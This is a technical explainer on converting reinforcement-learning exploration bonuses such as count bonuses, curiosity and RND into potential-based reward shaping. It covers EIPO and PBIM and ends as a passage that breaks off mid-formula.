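# Converting exploration bonuses into potential-based form

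## Exploration bonuses and the guarantee that potential-based rewards carry

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and it is the agent's only information about what the designer wants. In many tasks that number is almost always zero, so designers often add a second reward, an exploration bonus, for reaching situations the agent has rarely or never met. The bonus can get learning started when the task reward, which defines the goal, is too rare to learn from. But it also changes what the agent is maximising, and some agents end up collecting the bonus and neglecting the task.

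Potential-based reward shaping, a technique from 1999, adds reward in a form that provably leaves the best behaviour for the task unchanged. Exploration bonuses do not come in that form, and converting them takes some work because of how the bonuses arise and what the 1999 proof assumes.

### A task with a single reward

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained agents in the video game Doom, on a map of nine rooms connected by corridors. The agent has to find a vest in one particular room, and can move forward, left or right, or do nothing. Each run, or episode, ends when the agent finds the vest or after 2,100 time steps. The agent gets a reward of +1 for finding the vest and 0 for everything else. Even a perfect player needs about 350 steps to reach the vest from the farthest room.

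*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) sets out in full the standard vocabulary, which fits this game easily. The state s is the situation at one time step, here the latest four frames of the screen. The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. The reward R depends on the same step. A model with these parts is a Markov decision process, and a policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

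The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

U = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a vest 350 steps away adds only about 0.03 to the return. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Suppose the agent is at a junction where the left corridor leads to the vest in 100 steps and the right one in 120. If it plays optimally after choosing a corridor, Q is about 0.37 for left and 0.30 for right. An optimal policy picks the action with the highest such Q-value in every state, so it goes left.

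An agent that has never found the vest knows none of this. Every return it has seen is 0, so it has no reason to prefer left to right. It can only wander until it finds the vest by chance, which Pathak and colleagues consider futile in all but the simplest environments. An exploration bonus gives it something to learn from in the meantime. At each time step t, the agent receives R_t + B_t, where B_t is the bonus.

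### How three common bonuses work

The simplest bonus is based on visit counts. If n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, the bonus can be 1/n(s) or 1/√n(s). The square-root version gives a bonus of 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting works when states recur, but in a game that the agent sees as pixels, hardly any screen appears twice, so nearly every state would look new. One remedy is the pseudo-count. A statistical model estimates how likely each observation is, and the change in that estimate is used in place of a count, so a screen that resembles familiar ones is no longer treated as new.

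Pathak and colleagues reward surprise instead. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module predicts the result of the agent's action and gives a bonus based on the size of the error. They argue that predicting the next screen pixel by pixel would be a poor choice. For example, no model can predict where each leaf will be in a breeze, so the error would stay high and the agent would keep watching the leaves. The module therefore predicts learned features, using two networks that train together.

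The inverse model compresses the current and the next state into feature vectors φ(s_t) and φ(s_{t+1}), each 288 numbers long in the Doom experiments, and predicts from the pair which action the agent took. Leaves do not help with that prediction, so training gives the network no reason to encode them. The forward model takes φ(s_t) and the action and predicts φ(s_{t+1}). Its squared error, times a scaling constant η, is the bonus:

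B_t = (η/2) · ‖predicted φ(s_{t+1}) − actual φ(s_{t+1})‖²

The bonus is large in a new room, where the forward model predicts badly, and small in a corridor the agent has walked many times, where the model predicts well. The filter removes randomness unrelated to the agent's actions, but it may fail when the agent triggers the random event, as in tossing a coin.

Random Network Distillation (RND) computes an exploration bonus without predicting the future. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) use two networks. The target network has fixed random weights and maps each observation x to a vector f(x) that has no particular meaning. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent has collected. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs for the current observation.

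The prediction error measures novelty because neural networks err less on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on zeros mixed with varying proportions of one other digit, then measured the error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of the digit rose. Random events such as coin tosses cause less trouble here than for a forward model, because f(x) is a deterministic function of x. The error can still stay high for one unwanted reason: training may fail to find a good predictor even though one exists.

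Such bonuses drive exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, agents rewarded only with the RND bonus consistently found more than half of the rooms.

### Why the same step pays different amounts

In the Doom map, stepping through a doorway into a particular room earns a task reward of 0 both the first time and the thousandth. A square-root count bonus for the same step falls from 1 to about 0.03. The bonuses from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and RND depend on network weights, which in turn depend on every observation used in training so far. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module's features also keep changing while the inverse model learns. Burda and colleagues divide the RND bonus by a running estimate of how widely the bonus returns vary, so even its scale depends on the past.

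All three bonuses are thus nonstationary, meaning that the same step can earn different amounts at different points in training, and history-dependent, because the amount depends on what the agent has done and seen. An agent that has spent its first hours in the eastern rooms gets a larger bonus for entering a western one than an agent that began in the west, even when the state, action and next state are identical. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, conclude that almost all bonuses in this literature fall outside the standard framework, in which a reward is a function R(s, a, s′) of a single step. The curiosity and RND errors behave like such a function between network updates, but a count changes with every visit, even within one episode.

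How long the novelty lasts depends on what the bonus compares a state with. A global bonus compares it with everything the agent has met in training, and an episodic bonus only with the current episode. The simplest episodic bonus uses a count that resets at the start of each episode. E3B is more elaborate and measures how far an observation's features depart from those earlier in the episode. In simple navigation tasks, it comes close to an episodic count of positions, according to *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026). Some bonuses, such as NovelD, combine the two. NovelD rewards an increase in lifelong RND novelty from one state to the next, but only on the first visit to a state in that episode.

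Global and episodic bonuses change differently during training. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) tracked both in agents that used E3B together with NovelD. The global bonus shrank as the agent ran out of new experience. The episodic bonus rose once its feature network had settled, as the policy learned to collect it. A global bonus may therefore fade until the agent is guided mainly by the task reward, although it may already have misdirected the agent by then. An episodic count offers as much bonus in the ten-thousandth episode as in the first, so any distortion of the agent's goal is permanent.

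### The theorem of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell asked which rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Their answer uses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides that share the title of their paper, gives the definition: an added reward F has potential-based form if

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

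The potential-based reward F is the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Adding F to the original reward R provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance.

Klassen gives the example of a row of positions with potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, without discounting. Each step forward earns a reward of 3 and each step back a penalty of 3, so moving back and forth earns nothing overall. If the designer rewarded each step forward with 3 but didn't penalize steps back, the agent would gain reward from every round trip.

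The proof needs only the sum of the added rewards. Let the agent start in s₀ and pass through s₁, s₂ and so on without end. The discounted sum of F along the way is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). The two cancel. So do +γ²Φ(s₂) and −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. This is a telescoping sum. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term at the far end shrinks towards zero, and all that survives is −Φ(s₀). Whatever route the agent takes, its return with the added reward is

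U′ = U − Φ(s₀).

Q(s, a) is the average return over all the routes that can follow from taking a in s. Each of those routes begins in s, so each loses the same amount, and therefore

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The potential's term does not depend on the action a, so it shifts the value of every action in a given state equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. At the junction in the Doom map, a potential of 0.2 lowers the value of going left from 0.37 to 0.17 and the value of the other action from 0.30 to 0.10, so left is still better by 0.07.

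Klassen notes that the identity holds for any policy, not just optimal ones. A policy that comes close to the optimum with the added reward therefore comes equally close without it. This matters because agents seldom reach an exact optimum in practice.

A reward that cancels out in this way can still be useful, because it arrives earlier than the task reward. If the potential of each state equaled its optimal value, the best action at the junction would have Q′ = 0 and the other −0.07. The agent would learn after each step whether the step had set it back, without waiting for the vest. Nobody knows the optimal values in advance, but a rough estimate can serve. For a grid world in which each move earns a reward of −1 and goes as intended with probability 0.8, Ng, Harada and Russell used a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Forbes and colleagues report that a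 potential built on the value function made agents learn faster in such a world.

The theorem also has a converse. If an added reward is not potential-based, there is some choice of transitions and task rewards for which it changes the best policy, though in a particular environment it may do no harm. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* states that shaping preserves optimal behaviour "exactly when" it is potential-based. The "only when" half of that claim applies to rewards that must be safe in every environment.

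### Potentials that change, and discounting that has to match

The original theorem assumes a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma's (2026) review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this does not match exploration, where the bonus for a familiar state typically falls during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to potentials that change with time, using F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. The sum still telescopes if both terms that contain a given potential use its value at the time of arrival, and the result is Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, t).

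The agent must discount F by the same γ that appears inside F. If it uses a different factor δ, each later state s_t adds δ^(t−1) · (γ − δ) · Φ(s_t) to the return. Since the agent's actions affect which states it visits, these extra terms can change the ranking of policies. This matters for RND because Burda and colleagues estimate the values of the bonus and the task reward separately, and in some runs they discount the two by different factors. In those runs, the γ inside F must match the discount factor for the bonus.

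Devlin and Kudenko point out that the proofs also assume the agent chooses actions by comparing Q-values with one another. An agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value meets this condition, as does one that usually does so but occasionally acts at random. A rule that depended on the absolute size of a Q-value would not meet it, because the potential shifts that size.

### The potential left over at the end of an episode

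The telescoping argument let the sum run on for ever, so that the last term vanished. Real training stops. If an episode ends in state s_N after N steps, the cancellation leaves two terms:

U′ = U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The starting potential does not affect which policy is optimal, because the agent's actions cannot change where it starts. Those actions do determine where the episode ends, and often when, so the final term γ^N Φ(s_N) rewards the agent for finishing in a state of high potential.

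Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows the damage with an example. From a state of potential 0, one action ends the episode in a state of potential 1,000 with a task reward of 0, and another ends it in a state of potential 10 with a task reward of 100. The second action is better for the task. With the potential-based reward included, however, the first earns 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the first action earns more whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, which is far below the discount factors used in practice.

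The problem can arise even when a task doesn't have several goals. Doom episodes end after 2,100 steps wherever the agent is, and any state in which time runs out counts as a final state in this sum.

Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step. As he explains in the 2017 paper, this only moves the problem back one state, because the sum then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state, which the agent can also influence. His solution is to set the final state's potential to zero, regardless of its usual value. The shaping reward on the last step is then 0 − Φ(s_{N−1}), which removes the leftover term. In the example, the two endings are again worth 0 and 100. The rule applies only to the episode that ends in that state. If the agent passes through the same state in another episode, the ordinary potential can apply.

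With discounting, zero is the only constant that works as the final potential. Any other constant c would leave the term γ^N c, which depends on how long the episode lasts. A positive c would reward the agent for ending early, and a negative c would reward it for stalling. Without discounting, any constant would work.

If the potential has risen during the episode, the agent has received positive shaping rewards along the way, and setting the potential to zero at the end cancels them with a single negative reward on the final step. Grześ describes the accumulated potential as "neutralised". His analysis covers potentials that change during learning, so it can be combined with Devlin and Kudenko's extension.

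### A payment without a potential

The theorem applies to rewards derived from a potential function. An exploration bonus B_t is computed from a visit count or a prediction error, and neither specifies a function whose discounted change would equal B_t.

One shortcut is to use novelty itself as the potential. If w(s) is the RND error in state s, frozen on arrival and set to zero at the end of the episode, then γw(s′) − w(s) meets all the conditions. But this reward differs from the RND bonus because it rewards increases in novelty. An agent that steps from an unfamiliar room back into a familiar corridor loses roughly what it gained on entering the room. NovelD is close to this construction, but it rewards increases in novelty without penalizing decreases, so it loses the cancellation that the proof requires.

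No choice of potential can reproduce the original bonus at every step. If the final potential is zero, the discounted sum of potential-based rewards over an episode is −Φ(s₀), whether the agent searches all nine rooms or stands still. An exploration bonus must have a different total for each of these two agents, or it would give no reason to explore. A conversion that keeps the bonuses must therefore add negative rewards later in the episode to cancel them, and its potential must depend on the agent's history as well as its current state.

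## Checking whether a bonus changes the best policy

A bonus that is not potential-based may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular environment, so a designer should check this before converting it. A little arithmetic is often enough to check a simple count bonus. With a learned bonus such as RND, the designer has to look at how trained agents behave, and different faults can produce the same behaviour.

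### When waiting pays

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the corner. Reaching the goal earns a task reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. The exploration bonus is α/n(s), where n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited a tile in the current episode and α scales the bonus.

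An agent that turns on the spot stays on the same tile, so each turn counts as another visit and earns another bonus. The agent could therefore turn left and right for a while before moving on, which Forbes, Gupta and colleagues call "procrastinating". A wait of t steps multiplies the task reward by γ^t, so it costs 1 − γ^t. If the agent has been on the tile n times, including the present step, the wait earns α/(n+1), then α/(n+2), and so on. Waiting beats going straight on if

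1 − γ^t < α/(n+1) + γ·α/(n+2) + … + γ^(t−1)·α/(n+t).

Suppose the agent has just arrived on a new tile, so n = 1. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, the agent loses 0.005 and gains 0.01 by waiting one step, so waiting is worthwhile. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, it loses 0.01 and gains 0.0025, so it is better off not waiting.

Checking every value of t is unnecessary. The loss from waiting, 1 − γ^t, equals (1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^(t−1)), so each step of waiting loses 1 − γ and gains one bonus, both discounted equally. The bonuses shrink with each step, so if the first step of waiting doesn't raise the return, waiting longer won't either. In the α = 0.02 case, the second step gains a bonus of 0.0067 and still raises the return, while the third gains 0.005, which only offsets the loss.

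The count resets every episode, so this incentive does not fade over training. In DoorKey, agents trained with the unconverted bonus ended up taking about 60 steps per episode in the α = 0.02 setting and about 37 in the other, which is consistent with the calculation.

### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality values the goal at 1 wherever the agent is. If the goal is k steps away, it is worth only γ^k, and delaying it costs less. The inequality also omits the bonuses the agent would collect on the way to the goal, which waiting postpones as well. That makes waiting more expensive. Let W be the discounted total of task reward and bonuses from going straight on. If the path doesn't return to the same tile, a one-step wait pays when

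α/(n+1) > (1 − γ)·W.

In the α = 0.02 setting with the goal 40 steps away, the task reward is worth 0.82, and the bonuses on the way add at most 0.73, which would require a new tile at every step. The wait then loses at most about 0.008 and still earns 0.01, so the conclusion still holds.

The other setting is less clear-cut. If the goal were 350 steps away, as the vest can be in the Doom map, waiting one step would reduce the task reward by only 0.0003, far less than the 0.0025 it earns. If the agent could reach a new tile at every step, waiting would lose about 0.005 in total and be a mistake again, but with few new tiles ahead, the agent would stall.

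A bonus can pass the stalling test and still change the best policy, because waiting is only one way to delay the goal. Consider a grid where the agent can step in any direction without turning, with α = 0.015 and γ = 0.99. Waiting on a new tile earns 0.0075 and loses up to 0.01 through the delay. Stepping onto an unvisited tile and back earns about 0.022, but the two-step delay loses at most 0.020 if there are no other bonuses to postpone.

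No formula predicts the next RND or curiosity bonus, but a designer can measure the average bonus per step in a suspicious loop and compare it with (1 − γ)·W. If the average stays above that value, the agent gets a higher return by looping than by doing the task.

### Televisions and skulls

An event that no model can predict may keep earning a curiosity bonus indefinitely. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, using a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal and can move forward, turn its view 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

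The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They tried two bonuses, one based on predicting the features learned by an inverse model and the other on predicting the output of a fixed random network. The inverse model's filter is little help here, because the agent itself triggers the random event. The television drastically slowed learning, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if training ran long enough.

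The agent in this experiment eventually learned to reach the goal every time, so the result is milder than Forbes and colleagues suggest when they cite it as a case of an agent becoming "addicted" to a screen. The television delayed learning, but the experiment doesn't show that watching it forever would have earned more reward than going to the goal.

The same problem can arise without a television. In the RND study, Burda and colleagues also trained agents in Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room could not know whether its next step would take it across. The trained agent moved back and forth between two rooms, where its prediction error could never fall to zero. Its final mean score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

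RND avoids this trap, but its agents often kept approaching dangerous objects once they had collected all the task rewards they could reliably get. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls". They suggest that the bonus stays high because such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Dying was also less of a deterrent, because the bonus return continued past the end of a game.

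*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the dancing as a version of the television problem. In both, the agent returns to a source of bonus that has no value for the task, but the dancing comes from rarity and needs no randomness. An agent can explore usefully and still fixate. The dancing starts after the agent has collected the rewards it knows, and agents with RND scored 8,152 on average, far more than without a bonus.

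### Three faults that look alike

Suppose an agent in the Doom map keeps circling the eastern rooms and never fetches the vest. The bonus may have changed the best policy, so that circling earns more total reward than fetching the vest. If so, better training will make the agent circle more efficiently but won't teach it to fetch the vest.

Alternatively, the bonus may have faded after leading the agent into a bad habit. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the disappearance of the bonus as a serious drawback of RND, whose predictor eventually learns to match the target everywhere the agent goes. Once the bonus is gone, the optimum is correct again, but the agent learns only from the situations its current policy reaches. If that policy never comes near the vest, the agent's experience won't correct it. When Forbes and colleagues tested conversions with RND in a small grid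 world, they made the predictor learn very slowly, because a bonus that fell to zero would have preserved the optimum without any conversion.

The agent may instead never have found the vest. In the nine-room maze, the agents trained on the task reward alone failed in this way. A bonus that leads the agent to the wrong places can cause the same failure.

A navigation test in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily these faults can be confused. The agent earns 1 for every time step it spends at a spot at the top of a map. Red circles appear at random places along a corridor at the bottom, and their changing positions keep the RND bonus high throughout training. Over five runs, agents with RND did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone. Chen and colleagues use the test to illustrate how a bonus biases the agent's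 objective. But they also explain that an agent can chase the circles without ever discovering the reward at the top. Such an agent would fail even if going to the top earned more task reward and bonus combined.

To tell the faults apart, the designer needs separate records of the task reward and the bonus, and a policy known to do the task, such as a script or a recorded demonstration. If the circling policy earns more in total than the competent one, the bonus has changed the optimum. If the competent policy earns more, the problem is in training, and the designer can check the records to see whether the agent ever received the task reward and whether the bonus has faded. With a learned bonus, the designer should train the predictor on data from both policies before comparing them. Otherwise the competent policy will collect a large bonus just because the agent has never followed it.

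Converting the bonus to potential-based form helps directly only if the bonus changes which policies are best. Policy invariance does not guarantee that training will find an optimal policy. An agent that has never received the task reward needs better exploration, and a conversion that weakens the bonus could make its exploration worse.

### Turning the bonus down

Designers usually remedy fixation by scaling down the bonus, which is simpler than converting it. They multiply the bonus by a coefficient λ, so that the agent receives R_t + λB_t, and lower λ until the unwanted behaviour stops. Forbes and colleagues object that lowering λ may also remove the benefit of the bonus and does not in general guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same.

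At the junction in the Doom map, for example, if the corridors lead to the vest in 100 and 120 steps, the shorter one is worth 0.07 more, and any λ that keeps the difference in bonuses below 0.07 is safe. If they take 100 and 101 steps, the margin is only 0.004. λ must be small enough for the narrowest margin anywhere in the environment, and finding that margin requires the optimal values that the agent is supposed to learn. If two policies are equally good for the task, even the smallest bonus can favour one of them, which does not harm task performance but does change the set of optimal policies.

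The best coefficient also varies from game to game. Chen and colleagues tried several values with RND on a selection of Atari games, and none was consistently better than the rest. Scaling the bonus to about the size of the task reward greatly improved results in James Bond but worsened them in Yars' Revenge. How hard a game is to explore did not reliably predict the best coefficient either. Researchers regard James Bond as easy to explore, yet a large bonus worked better there than a small one.

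Chen and colleagues therefore developed Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), which adjusts the balance during training. EIPO trains two policies, one on the task reward alone and one on a mixture of task reward and bonus. Ideally, the mixed policy should earn as much task reward as the best possible policy for the task. Nobody knows what that policy would earn, so EIPO uses the task-only policy as a stand-in. The mixed policy is trained on

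(1 + μ)·R_t + B_t,

where μ is a multiplier that the algorithm updates from time to time:

μ ← μ − β · (task return of the mixed policy − task return of the task-only policy),

with β as the step size. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the other, μ rises and the task counts for more. If it earns more, the bonus is evidently helping, and μ falls. The two policies take turns collecting data, and EIPO estimates how each would have done on the other's data. These estimates rely on the policies staying similar.

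In the navigation test, μ fell for roughly the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent found the task reward, and rose after about a million steps. EIPO did better than RND and better than training on the task reward alone.

The main test covered 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. Chen and colleagues estimated the probability that each method would beat an agent trained only on the task reward. It was 0.49, or about even odds, for RND with a single coefficient for all games, and 0.65 for EIPO with RND (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67). In the games that need exploration, where RND beat the task reward alone, EIPO's average score was about the same as that of the best RND variant, although the uncertainty was large.

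EIPO also beat a version of RND that reduced the bonus on a fixed schedule, with a probability of 0.59. μ rose during training in most games but fell in some. In Carnival, a late fall in μ coincided with a jump in the score, when a fixed schedule would have kept the bonus low. This is a problem for any method that removes the bonus on a fixed schedule, including PIES, which achieves policy invariance by reducing the weight of the added reward to zero.

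EIPO itself has no such guarantee, as Forbes and colleagues point out, and it needs additional networks and computation. Its safeguard is only as good as the task-only policy. If neither policy has found the task reward, both earn zero, and μ doesn't change however long the bonus drives the mixed policy. EIPO's gains also depend on the bonus, and were less consistent in preliminary tests with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module than with RND.

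## Deducting the whole bonus at the end of the episode

Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM) gives the agent its exploration bonuses as usual, then subtracts them all on the last step of the episode. Forbes and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as an alternative to tuning the bonus coefficient. Unlike EIPO, it needs no second policy and almost no extra computation, and it provably leaves the task's optimal policies unchanged.

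### A potential made of future bonuses

Take an episode of N steps, numbered 0 to N − 1, with a bonus B_t at each step. Let U_t be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t to the end:

U_t = B_t + γB_{t+1} + γ²B_{t+2} + … + γ^(N−1−t)·B_{N−1}.

Everything after the first term equals γU_{t+1}, so

B_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}.

If the potential at step t is Φ_t = −U_t, the right-hand side becomes γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t. Any sequence of bonuses, whether from counts, curiosity or RND, therefore already has potential-based form.

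That can't be enough to make a bonus harmless, or no bonus would ever change the best policy. The problem is in what remains after the telescoping. From step t to the end of the episode, rewards of this form add up to

γ^(N−t)·Φ_N − Φ_t,

discounted back to step t. No bonuses follow the end of the episode, so U_N and Φ_N are zero. What remains is −Φ_t, or U_t, the sum of all the bonuses still to come. In the 1999 theorem, the next action can't affect Φ_t. Here the potential depends on what the agent does next, and the remaining term favours whichever action leads to more bonus.

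Forbes and colleagues turn this into a boundary condition. A reward γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t leaves the optimal policies unchanged if, at every step t, the expected value of γ^(N−t)·Φ_N − Φ_t does not depend on the agent's action at that step. Grześ's rule for episodes meets the condition by making the first term zero and using a Φ_t that the action can't change. But the condition also allows both terms to depend on the action if the effects cancel. PBIM relies on this cancellation, keeping Φ_t = −U_t throughout the episode and changing only the potential at the end.

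### The reward on the last step

To find the right final potential, Forbes and colleagues require the remaining term to be zero at the start of the episode. That gives γ^N·Φ_N + U_0 = 0, or

Φ_N = −U_0/γ^N.

Rewards before the last step don't involve Φ_N, so they are still the original bonuses. The reward on the last step is

F_{N−1} = γΦ_N − Φ_{N−1} = −U_0/γ^(N−1) + B_{N−1}.

The first term contains −B_{N−1}, which cancels the last bonus. The agent never receives that bonus, and the final reward consists only of deductions for the earlier ones:

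F_{N−1} = −(sum over n from 0 to N − 2 of γ^(n+1−N)·B_n).

The exponents are negative, so each deduction is larger than the bonus it cancels by a factor of 1/γ for every step between them, which compensates for discounting.

Suppose an episode has four steps, γ is 0.9 and the first three bonuses are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The final reward is

−(1/0.9³ + 0.5/0.9² + 0.25/0.9) = −(1.372 + 0.617 + 0.278) = −2.267.

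Discounted to the start of the episode, the bonuses are worth 1 + 0.45 + 0.2025 = 1.6525. The final reward is worth −2.267 × 0.9³ = −1.6525, so the total is zero.

The potential contains future bonuses, which nobody can know in advance, but the program never has to calculate it. Before the last step, the difference between the two potentials is simply the current bonus. By the last step, all the bonuses in the formula are in the past. The program only needs a running total C, which starts at zero and changes after each bonus:

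C ← (C + B_t)/γ.

In the example, C rises from 0 to 1.111, then 1.790, then 2.267. When the episode ends, the agent receives −C in place of the last bonus.

The exponent is easy to get wrong. In the 2025 ADOPS paper, Forbes and colleagues restate the formula with the exponent i − N, where i is the step of the bonus, but leave the deduction on step N − 1. This makes the deduction too large by a factor of 1/γ. In the example, the deduction would be 2.519 and the discounted total would be −0.184 instead of zero. At γ = 0.99, the agent would lose about 1% of the bonus it had collected, so the reward would slightly discourage exploration and could change the best policy. A later formula in the same paper correctly divides U_0 by γ^(N−1).

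*Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Intrinsic Motivation (Student Abstract)* (Forbes and Roberts, 2024) also has N in the exponent, but it places the deduction one step later, at step N, where that exponent does give a total of zero. For either placement, the correct exponent is the step of the bonus minus the step of the deduction.

### Why the best policy stays the same

A total of zero over the whole episode is not quite enough for the proof, because the agent also makes decisions partway through. Suppose it is about to act at step t. With PBIM's final potential, the converted rewards from here to the end add up to

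U_t − U_0/γ^t.

U_0 consists of the bonuses before step t and the bonuses from step t onward. The second group contributes γ^t·U_t, which becomes U_t when divided by γ^t and cancels. What remains is

−(B_0/γ^t + B_1/γ^(t−1) + … + B_{t−1}/γ).

This is minus the running total at step t, or −C_t. It contains only bonuses that the agent has already received, so nothing it does from now on can change it. For any policy and any action,

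Q′ = Q − C_t.

As in the 1999 theorem, every available action loses the same amount, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. Forbes and colleagues reach the same result in their longer paper, although one sum in the printed proof has the exponent n where it should have n − t.

The four-step example shows the cancellation. After two steps, C is 1.790. If the agent then receives the bonus of 0.25 and the deduction of 2.267, these remaining rewards are worth 0.25 − 0.9 × 2.267 = −1.790. If it finds a bonus of 3 instead, the deduction rises to 5.322, and they are still worth 3 − 0.9 × 5.322 = −1.790. If the third step turns out to be the last, the agent receives −1.790 immediately. The agent therefore can't gain by finding more novelty or by choosing when the episode ends.

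The deduction also removes the incentive to stall in DoorKey, where waiting one step on a new tile earned a bonus of 0.01 with γ = 0.995. If the episode ends 40 steps after the agent receives that bonus, PBIM deducts 0.01/0.995^40, or about 0.0122. Discounted to the time of the wait, this deduction is exactly 0.01 and cancels the bonus. The delay still reduces the agent's task reward.

At the start of an episode C is zero, so each policy has exactly the same expected return as it would have from the task reward alone. This is true even if the agent sees only part of its surroundings, as in DoorKey, where it sees at most a 7-by-7 area in front of it. As with other potential-based rewards, γ must equal the discount factor the agent applies to the bonus.

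An agent that predicted its returns perfectly would have no reason to collect these bonuses, since the deduction always cancels them. PBIM can encourage exploration only while the agent has yet to learn this. Bonuses arrive immediately but the deduction comes at the end of the episode, so the agent needs time to connect the two. Forbes and colleagues describe this as extending the reward horizon, the delay between an action and the rewards that depend on it. Much work on reward shaping tries to shorten that delay so that agents learn faster. In PBIM, a long delay is useful because the agent takes longer to learn that the bonuses cancel out.

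The theorem doesn't cover how long this will take. If the agent learns about the deduction before it finds the task reward, it may stop exploring too soon. If it learns about the deduction slowly, it may keep pursuing bonuses for much of its training. PBIM also fixes when the deduction happens, while other conversions let the designer choose. In long episodes, the deduction can become very large.

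### Bonuses that depend on later actions

The proof assumes that the bonuses before step t can no longer change. Forbes and colleagues call a bonus future-agnostic if its value at a given step does not depend on the agent's later actions. It may depend on the current action and anything earlier, including all previous episodes.

A bonus given immediately may still fail to meet this condition, because a training program can record a whole episode before calculating the rewards. The bonus for an early step may then depend on later steps.

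Suppose the bonus for step 0 is 1 if the agent goes left at step 1, and 0 if it goes right. With γ = 0.9, the final deduction is worth −1.11 at step 1 if the agent goes left and 0 if it goes right. Over the whole episode, the bonus cancels the deduction. But the usual learning algorithms evaluate an action only by the rewards that follow it, and the bonus is part of the reward for step 0. The agent would learn to go right even if going left earned 1 more in task reward.

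Forbes and colleagues give empowerment as the key example of a bonus that breaks the assumption. An empowerment bonus rewards the agent for being in states where its actions strongly influence what happens next. It measures this influence by the mutual information between the agent's actions and future states, which is how much knowing one tells you about the other. A junction with several usable exits would earn a larger bonus than a dead end. The bonus for reaching a state therefore depends partly on what the agent does afterwards, so PBIM cannot guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same.

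According to Forbes and colleagues, RND and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module satisfy the assumption. The RND predictor has learned only from past experience, and the curiosity module's bonus depends on no action later than the current one.

Whether a program satisfies this condition can still depend on implementation details. For example, a program using RND divides the bonuses by an estimate of their scale. If it updates that estimate with a whole batch of steps before dividing, the first bonuses in the batch depend slightly on the agent's later actions. An estimate based only on earlier batches avoids this.

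### Subtracting the average bonus

PBIM preserves the ranking of actions but changes the values the agent has to learn. Exploration bonuses are almost always positive, so the running total C tends to grow during an episode. Since Q′ = Q − C_t, states the agent usually reaches late look worse than states it reaches early.

Forbes and colleagues warn that the agent may at first learn to regard areas near the beginning as good and areas near the end as bad. In exploration tasks, the opposite is often true. When an agent in the Doom map finds the vest, it gets its task reward of 1 and, on the same step, the deduction for every bonus in the episode. If the deduction is much larger than 1, finding the vest seems bad to the agent until it learns that the deduction would have come anyway. The theorem implies that an agent that learns accurate values will correct this mistake, but doing so may take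 a lot of training.

The normalised version of PBIM reduces this bias by subtracting the average bonus, B̄, from each bonus before the last step:

F_t = B_t − B̄.

On the last step, it deducts these adjusted bonuses in the same way as before:

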